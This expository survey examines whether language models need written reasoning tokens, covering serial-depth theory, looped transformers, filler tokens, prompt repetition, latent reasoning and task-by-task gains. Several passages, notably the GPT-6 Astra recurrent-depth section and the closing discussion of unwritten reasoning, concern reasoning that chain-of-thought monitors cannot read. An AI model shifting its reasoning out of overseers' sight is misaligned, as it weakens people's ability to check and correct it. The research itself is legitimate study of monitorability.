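Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) partly filled that gap in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* by proving that 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for any fixed-state problem of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. They conclude that a network with 32 layers, like some small language models, can handle lists of up to 107 items, and one with 80 layers up to 440,000. With the rounding, their formula gives 64 and about 262,000. Either way, an 80-layer network could in principle track any list of swaps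 that a person is likely to type, without using reasoning tokens.

"In principle" means that suitable weights exist. To find out what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. For each network, they recorded the longest sequence at which it was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers. Widening the layers helped much less. With 6 layers, making them eight times as wide raised the length from about 9 to about 30.

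These networks were trained only on this task, so their results are closer to a best case than to a forecast for a general language model. Transformers did worse in *The Lagrangian Brain*, where two-layer and six-layer models tracked at most 14.4% of lists of length 40 without error, even though the training data included lists that long. A looped transformer, which reused its layers more often on longer lists, did no better.

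Researchers have found the same bottleneck inside general language models. To answer "In which country was the composer of *Boléro* born?", a model has to identify Ravel and then look up his birthplace. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which early layers found the intermediate answer and later layers used it. Many errors occurred because the model found the intermediate answer too late, leaving too few layers for the second lookup. When the researchers fed that late result back into an earlier layer, some wrong answers became correct. Writing "Ravel" would do something similar, because the next forward pass could start from it.

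A model can answer correctly without going through these steps, since it may have learned a direct association between *Boléro* and France. In one study that Pan and colleagues cite, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were unavailable. Unwritten reasoning is also hard to learn, because the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), most theoretical work has focused on what transformers can express and much less on what they can learn.

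The theorems do not guarantee that a trained model will use written steps well, either, because the theoretical network carries out every step correctly. Suppose a trained model has a 99.9% chance of updating the five balls correctly at each swap and never notices a mistake. Its chance of getting through 1,000 swaps without an error is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%.

Given the conjecture, the first claim is therefore well supported for inputs of unlimited length, but it can rarely be used to determine whether a particular model needs reasoning tokens for the problems in a benchmark. That requires experiments on the model.

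### Adding layers or reusing them

The bound comes from the number of layers, so adding layers relaxes it. A *looped transformer* also relaxes it, by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper proves that if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, a single set of weights can solve any given fixed-state problem at every length. Such a transformer can also determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, if the input includes enough blank filler tokens.

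Written tokens are less efficient by this measure, because a logarithmic number of them leaves a transformer within TC<sup>0</sup>. But the comparison counts steps, not total computation. Each loop processes every input token again, whereas each written token adds only one more token to process.

Even with a number of loops that grows with log n, a looped transformer cannot work out the output of every logic circuit described in its input unless NC = P, which most researchers consider false. A polynomial number of written tokens is enough for that problem, and more loops would also help. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. In that sense, the hardest problems require repeated computation, and written tokens are one way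 to get it.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure of how much serial computation a model can do without writing. Across models with downloadable weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It depends on a model's design and barely changes with later training, so two models with the same depth may differ greatly in how well they answer directly.

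### GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses *recurrent depth*, another name for looping. As Fortune (2026) explained, the concern was that part of the model's reasoning would no longer be in natural language, making it harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that the report had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

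How much a factor of two matters depends on the problem. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, going from 32 to 64 layers raises the longest list of swaps a model can track from 64 to 16,384. But if a problem's serial steps grow in proportion to its length, doubling the layers only doubles the length a single pass can handle. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders cannot turn Pachocki's statement into a number.

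It also matters whether the comparison covers one token or a whole response. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. In some looped designs, the early loops for one token can use what the late loops computed for previous tokens. A chain of unwritten steps can then grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops. In his statement, Pachocki does not say whether Astra works this way.

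Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considered the reaction overblown. He pointed to Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer network without the extra memory, but takes almost twice the computation. Its developers found that more than two passes hardly helped further. Raschka argued that looping does not in itself suppress a written chain of thought, because it adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. He wrote that a model with more loops may need fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger model.

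A stronger model may also write less because it makes fewer mistakes to correct. A drop in reasoning tokens from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence of hidden serial reasoning. A better test would be to give both models longer and longer lists of swaps, allow no written working, and see at what length each starts to fail.

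## Whether the words matter or only the extra computation

Reasoning tokens might help a model only because they give it more computation, regardless of what the words mean. Researchers can test this by replacing the written reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions to compute in. If the extra computation alone explains the benefit, filler tokens should raise accuracy about as much as written reasoning does.

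### What dots can and cannot do

Filler tokens, such as dots, give the model extra positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. Suppose the question is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model can retrieve 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them at the position that produces the answer.

Filler tokens, such as dots, don't add layers to the network. Unlike a written reasoning token, a dot cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer, because it is the same whatever the network has computed. Filler can therefore help with sub-tasks that the network can do in parallel, but it cannot increase the number of steps the network can do in sequence when each step needs the previous result.

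The theorems on serial steps are consistent with this. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer stays within TC<sup>0</sup> with any polynomial number of filler tokens. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler does add power within that limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) distinguishes padding, which widens the computation, from looping, which deepens it.

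Pfau and colleagues built a task that suits filler dots. The model gets a list of multi-digit items, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Each dot can add one pair of items, and the next layer can check for a third item that completes the sum, without using another dot's result. The answer depends only on whether such an item turns up at any dot.

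The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer on this task from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit items, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which was close to guessing, even though the version without dots made five times as many passes through its training data. But the network learned to use dots only when half of its training examples contained written working that split the problem into the same independent sums. Trained on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, it did no better than without them. In eight of nine runs, written working whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Most human reasoning builds on earlier steps in this way, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler.

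### Filler and pause tokens before 2025

Tests on the large models of the time had already found no benefit from extra tokens without reasoning in them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced its chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, with strings of dots up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some sets it fell slightly. When they had a model reword the chains, accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy therefore depended on the content of the reasoning rather than its exact phrasing.

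The content of the reasoning mattered much more on some questions than on others. In an "early answering" test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model to answer from what it had so far. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy by only one point.

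The dots may have failed because the model had never learned to use them. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a *pause token* to the vocabulary of a one-billion-parameter model. They inserted it at random points in the pretraining text, and during fine-tuning they put 10 or 50 copies after each question. The model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When they added pause tokens only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and less frequent, and the GSM8K score dropped.

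Later models sometimes gained from filler without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested six kinds of filler on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones gained much less. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit because they have little capacity. But 12.4 points was the best result from many combinations of filler and length, and the scoring only compared the probabilities of the option letters. Almost any change to the prompt can shift a small model's preference between letters, so the result is weak evidence that the model did useful computation at the filler positions.

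### Claude Opus 4.5 recovers 6 of 45 points

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, ran a stricter test on stronger models. The main dataset has 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt avoided the usual benchmarks because Opus 4.5 appeared to have memorised many of their answers.

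Each prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the response with "Answer:", so the model could not write a thinking block or any other working before its answer. The filler was the sequence "1 2 3 …" up to 300. Another version stated the problem five times and had no filler.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy on the 907 problems |
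|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.2% |
| Direct answer after filler to 300 | 51.0% |
| Direct answer, problem stated five times | 51.2% |
| With 12,000 reasoning tokens | 90.6% |

The model can answer many of these problems with no written working. Written reasoning added 45 points and filler only 6, so extra computation without content recovered about an eighth of the gain. More filler would not have closed the gap, since counting to 1,000 gave 51.5% and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. The type of filler hardly mattered either, with dots giving 50% and placeholder Latin text 51%.

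This comparison may understate what extra computation can do. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to reason in writing, and nothing suggests it trained the model to use filler. The figure also comes from one model and one set of problems. Greenblatt ran the test with reasoning mainly to check the answer key, not to measure the value of the words.

The second dataset contains generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. For this dataset, the filler was a count to 100, and the problem appeared ten times in the repeated version. The table shows direct-answer accuracy on both datasets.

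| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeated | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1–47.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
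| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from either method. The models that gained most were generally those that already gave the best direct answers. Jang and colleagues found the reverse. Guessing between a few answer letters cannot explain Greenblatt's result, because the models had to produce a number. Both datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with calculation.

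Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 21 points, although it raised the model's score on competition problems by 7. Greenblatt does not explain the drop, but the filler may have disrupted the format of the answers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports this problem in Qwen3.5-397B. The model got about 91% of four-digit multiplications right with no filler. With lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler, it dropped the short answer format and wrote long outputs, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

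### Was it the wording of the prompt?

Greenblatt's prompt told the model that it would get filler "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". A commenter on the post objected that this sentence might raise accuracy by itself, by suggesting that a correct answer was important. Greenblatt tested the objection on Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
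| Filler, without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

When the model was told it would get filler tokens but received none, its score stayed within one percentage point of its 45.2% baseline, so the gain from filler came from the tokens themselves.

That still doesn't prove that the model worked on the problem at the filler positions, because extra tokens also change the position of other text in the prompt and how the network spreads its attention. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by blocking the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading anything before them. On multiplication problems without solved examples, the gain from filler remained. It cannot have come from work on the question at those positions, since they had no access to it. Some of the benefit of filler in other experiments may have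 the same cause.

The size of the effect also varies with the model, the task and the filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on nested arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task from the numbers, but every type of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

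### Reading the values at the dots

The best evidence that models use filler to work on the question comes from looking inside the network. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems with known intermediate values. One task was to add two atomic numbers. Another was to solve a small chain of equations by multiplying a given number, using the product to find a second variable, and calculating the answer from that.

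Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on the sum of two facts, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. The equations gained more even though each of their steps depends on the one before, because the chain is short enough to fit within the network's layers and filler gives each step more positions to use.

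To see what the networks computed, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal values at each layer and filler position into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

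A value can be present without affecting the answer, so the researchers also copied the stored values at the dots from one question into another similar one. In one test, the two questions asked for different facts plus the same number. After the copying, the answer to the question the values came from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had almost the full effect, while copying the other 41 had very little.

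Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in successively higher layers, in the same order as in a direct answer without filler, but spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task. The result fits the account of filler as extra width. On that account, filler lets the model spread the same single-pass computation over more token positions, while a written step lets it begin another pass from a result it has already reached.

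These experiments also contradict Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi-K2.5 cannot produce correct answers without reasoning step by step. Brauer and colleagues closed the thinking block before the model had written anything in it and asked for only the answer. Kimi-K2.5 got 39% of the two-fact sums right, and 48% with filler. Guessing would almost never give the right sum, so the model can answer directly, and its near-zero scores in the earlier study must have had another cause.

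### Why repeating the question helps

Repeating the problem helped Opus 4.5 as much as filler did, and it helped several weaker models more. Qwen3-235B gained 4 points on the competition problems from repetition and 1 from counting. Repetition adds no new information, but its content is relevant to the problem, unlike a row of dots.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each prompt twice in a row. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. Their explanation is that a language model processes text from left to right, so it processes the first words of a question without information from the last ones. When it reaches the second copy, it can use the whole question to process every word. Padding the prompt to the same length with full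 stops did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone did not cause the gains.

Repeating the prompt helped most where order matters most. On multiple-choice questions, it helped more when the options came before the question. In a custom test, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question placed after the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 21% with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

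Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but did not force direct answers as Greenblatt did, so responses on the mathematics benchmarks could still contain some working. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the question made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 tests, with better results in five and worse in one. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question. Part of the benefit of reasoning tokens may therefore come from processing the question a second time, which a user can achieve more cheaply by pasting it twice.

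### Higher accuracy from one rotated hidden state

One experiment seems to show that models need far less written reasoning than they produce. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a single *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents one token position at one layer. Across 25 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% with a direct prompt to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain-of-thought.

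The method has four steps for each question:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers save the hidden state at every token of it.
2. They insert each saved state, one at a time, at the end of a prompt that asks for only the answer, and let the model respond.
3. They compare each response with the correct answer. States that led to a correct response are "recovering" states, and the rest are "failed" states.
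4. They average each group and combine the averages into a direction, d = c<sup>+</sup> − 0.5 c<sup>−</sup>, where c<sup>+</sup> is the recovering average and c<sup>−</sup> the failed one. They then rotate the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in this direction, without changing its length, and let the model respond.

Step 3 requires the correct answer, so the experiment shows that a suitable hidden state exists for most questions but doesn't give a way to find one when the answer is unknown. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried two ways to find one without the answer. Averaging the direction over all the questions in a task left Llama at 46% and Qwen at 50%, about the same as with direct prompts. Training a model to predict the direction from the prompt did no better.

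The comparison with chain-of-thought accuracy is also unequal. Llama's chains averaged 197 tokens, so the researchers could try nearly 200 states per question and keep the ones that worked. This resembles pass@k with an oracle more than pass@1, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting got only one attempt. On a yes-or-no question, even states that pushed the model at random would often produce the correct answer, and their average could just encode "yes". Late states in a chain may also contain a result that the model reached by writing out the earlier steps. Because the direction is built from those written steps, the experiment cannot show that they were unnecessary.

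The rotated model also didn't always answer directly. When a problem required calculation, it still wrote out its working in a shorter form. Its responses averaged 19 tokens. Llama wrote only 3 tokens on true-or-false logic expressions, but 39 on GSM8K, including sums such as "$21 + $50 = $71".

### Models trained to reason without words

Filler provides neither readable words nor a way to return a result to the bottom of the network. Some researchers have trained models that return results without using words. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the network's last hidden state directly becomes its next input. Each step can then build on the previous one, as in a written chain of thought, but a person cannot read the steps. If such models matched written reasoning, the benefit of reasoning step by step would come from returning results rather than from the language.

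*Implicit chain of thought* removes the reasoning steps from the output. The model first learns from worked solutions, and its trainers then delete the written steps a few at a time until only the answer is left. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Deng and colleagues reached more than 50% on GSM8K this way in 2024. Goyal's pause-token model scored 8.5%, but the two models also differed in other ways. In 2025, Su and colleagues mixed words with tokens that people cannot interpret. In 2026, Ramji and colleagues proposed training a model to use an "abstract" chain of thought so that responses take less computation.

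Training models to get more out of filler has been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on multiplication and arithmetic. The model came to strongly favour certain fillers, such as lists of colours or fruits, and its accuracy improved. But filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering without filler. Training it on examples with filler and correct answers didn't produce one either.

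Even without these methods, models are getting better at unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

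Baherwani and colleagues found that, with reasoning turned off and no filler, GPT-5.2 got 23% of the nested arithmetic problems right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. OpenAI's interface did not let them begin the response with "Answer:", and they warn that this may have affected which responses they scored. Someone would have to check the outputs for written working before attributing the whole difference to progress in unwritten reasoning.

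## Which tasks gain from reasoning tokens

The filler experiments mostly used arithmetic, where written reasoning can help a lot, but many questions people ask language models involve no calculation. Across kinds of task, the measured effect of written reasoning ranges from gains of more than 60 points to losses of more than 20.

### Calculation and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers.

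| Kind of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All others | 0.7 points |

They don't count the last figure as a success, because a chain of thought also uses more computation than a direct answer.

Authors tend to pick tasks that suit their method, so averages from published papers may be biased. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets, and checked the answer's position in each output to make sure direct answers came early. The largest gains from reasoning were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, the benchmark that MATH500 comes from. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, scores were about the same with and without reasoning.

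Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning. On these datasets, chain-of-thought prompting gave a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 comparisons across the 14 models. Of these 59 gains, 26 were on MMLU and a harder version of it, which mix questions from many school and university subjects. Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

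Checking for an equals sign is a rough test, since one appears only if the model attempts a calculation. But it predicts gains better than the number of steps in a question does. For example, questions in the MuSiQue dataset require a model to link several facts, but chain-of-thought prompting didn't improve the overall score on them.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps models plan a solution or carry it out. In one GSM8K problem, for example, a count of 48 people is 20% too high. Planning means recognizing that 48 has to be divided by 1.2, and carrying out the plan means doing the division to get 40. Models wrote each plan as a short Python program or, for logic puzzles, as a set of formal statements. They then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software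 ran the plan.

For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one. This fits the computational argument that written tokens carry intermediate results from one forward pass to the next. Software that carried out the plan did better still in most cases, even though the researchers gave no credit, or only a random guess, for plans it couldn't read. The researchers call chain of thought a "poor (but universal)" substitute for such software.

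The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, using questions about health data rather than contest mathematics. Its 4,084 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, concern 200 people who wore fitness trackers. The model gets up to 500 days of data on heart rate, sleep and activity, along with blood test results. About a third of the questions are about what the data mean for the person's health. The rest require calculations, such as working out how long a measurement took to return to normal.

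The two prompts differed only in their last instruction, which asked for either step-by-step reasoning or a single letter.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 60.2% | +19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 50.6% | +18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 51.2% | +17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 34.7% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 72.9% | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.9% | 19.6% | +1.7 |
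| Gemma 3 4B | 20.6% | 19.8% | −0.8 |

Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points on questions about a single measurement, such as heart rate, and up to 14 points on questions that combine several measurements.

Although the subject is health, arithmetic is probably the main reason for the gains. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run Python code, its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9% on the calculation questions, but only from 63.5% to 68.1% on the interpretation questions.

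Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 1.6 points is harder to interpret because the model may have used a thinking block under both prompts, in which case both scores reflect reasoning. The smallest models scored only about 20% even with written working, so they probably couldn't do the calculations reliably under either prompt.

### Facts that are hard to recall

Sprague and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning on knowledge questions that involve no mathematics. Two studies of newer reasoning models qualify that finding. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested questions that call for a single fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of popular facts by 11.3 points and of rare facts by 20.1 points. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 12 points on questions asked in the usual direction and 19 on reversed ones.

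Factual questions need no calculation, but thinking might still help by making the model's samples more varied or by letting it derive the fact from others it knows. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* considers both explanations but favours a simpler one, that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning tokens can help a model recall facts. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation, whatever the tokens contain, as with filler tokens. The rest comes from their content, because writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. For example, a model asked about a band's venue might list the band's members and home city before naming the venue. False statements in the reasoning are a risk, and the researchers improved accuracy by favouring responses whose stated facts were all correct.

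These results seem to conflict with OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking adds little or nothing. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the benchmark and lists simple factual questions among the tasks that gain little from thinking and may even suffer. Difficulty probably explains the apparent conflict, since a model that already recalls a fact reliably has nothing to gain, and the largest improvements were on rare facts and reversed questions.

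### Difficulty relative to the model

In mathematics too, the gain depends on how hard a problem is for the particular model. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the MATH500 problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. The model answered each problem 16 times with its thinking block and 16 times with the block left empty, under a limit of 16,000 tokens, which was enough for most responses to finish.

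Thinking and the empty thinking block were about equally accurate on levels 1 to 3, with the empty block slightly ahead on level 1. Thinking had a clear advantage only on the harder problems, and even at level 4 it raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller model from the same family and two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: empty block | Thinking | Gain | 7B model: empty block | Thinking | Gain |
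|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.8% | 79.0% | 9.2 | 85.1% | 87.9% | 2.8 |
| MATH500 | 67.2% | 80.6% | 13.4 | 80.6% | 90.2% | 9.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.0% | 29.4% | 15.4 | 24.2% | 53.5% | 29.3 |

On the easy GSM8K problems, thinking helped the smaller model about three times as much as the larger one. On the AIME, it helped the larger model almost twice as much, because the smaller one failed most problems even with thinking enabled. The token limit may have caused some of those failures, since the smaller model's AIME responses averaged 12,073 tokens.

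These gains come only from the thinking block, since the 7B model still wrote an average of 283 tokens on GSM8K and 1,929 on the AIME when the block was empty. The gains also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 18.6 points for the same model on MATH500, nearly twice what Zhang and colleagues measured.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to choose whether to think. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for leaving the thinking block empty. After training, the 7B model skipped thinking on 99.6% of GSM8K problems, 76.6% of MATH500 problems and 6.3% of AIME problems. Its responses were 40% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on each benchmark. Training on 40,000 mathematics problems could by itself explain the higher accuracy, but the model had clearly learned to save thinking for problems where it helps.

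Thinking raised MMLU scores by 12 points for the 7B model and 15 for the 1.5B model, which seems to contradict the finding that reasoning adds little on MMLU outside mathematics. However, part of the gain may come from formatting. With an empty thinking block, the 1.5B model scored 20.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

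### Apple's puzzles

Benchmarks come with only a few levels of difficulty, and models may have seen the questions in training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems with four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

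The researchers, who work at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-thinking model built on the same base. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples for each puzzle size. The results fell into three ranges:

| Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Low | Non-thinking models did as well or better, with fewer tokens |
| Medium | Thinking models did better |
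| High | Both scored zero |

On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early in its reasoning and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the solution late, after several wrong attempts. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write less, although most were far below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, and the models still failed at roughly the same puzzle size.

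Many readers took the collapse as evidence that these models cannot really reason. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, instead attributes the collapse to the test. In one of the four puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers included such cases and marked the models wrong.

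Lawsen also argued that the models hit their output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token response has room for the solution with 12 disks but not 13. Most models failed at eight or nine disks, however. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the cap alone doesn't explain the failures. Lawsen argued that the models stopped on purpose, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

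However, a program is a plan, and Apple's puzzles also required the models to carry one out. Sprague and colleagues had found that earlier models had more trouble carrying out a plan than making one. This would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep responses short, the researchers asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so neither the token limit nor a tendency to avoid writing long lists can be the whole explanation. Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, because the model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat once the tests used only solvable versions. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person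 boat, where there are few solutions.

The replies are mainly about the hardest puzzles. They do not overturn the comparison at low and medium difficulty, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics. The exact puzzle sizes at which the models failed apply only to models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to three of the puzzles with reasoning models. *LEAD* (2026) uses two of them, with the best strategy in the prompt, to compare solving many steps in one response with asking for one move at a time. Outside researchers could not repeat Apple's comparison on a model like Claude Fable 5.2, because it has no non-thinking mode.

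### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

Written reasoning can also make models much less accurate. To find such cases, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected psychology studies in which people did worse when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, they sorted these studies into six types and adapted one of each type for language models.

They expected three of the six to carry over to models, because the difficulty seemed to come from language itself:

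- In an artificial grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them too.
- In a face recognition task, it picks out a person from five similar faces.
- In a classification task, it learns labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly.

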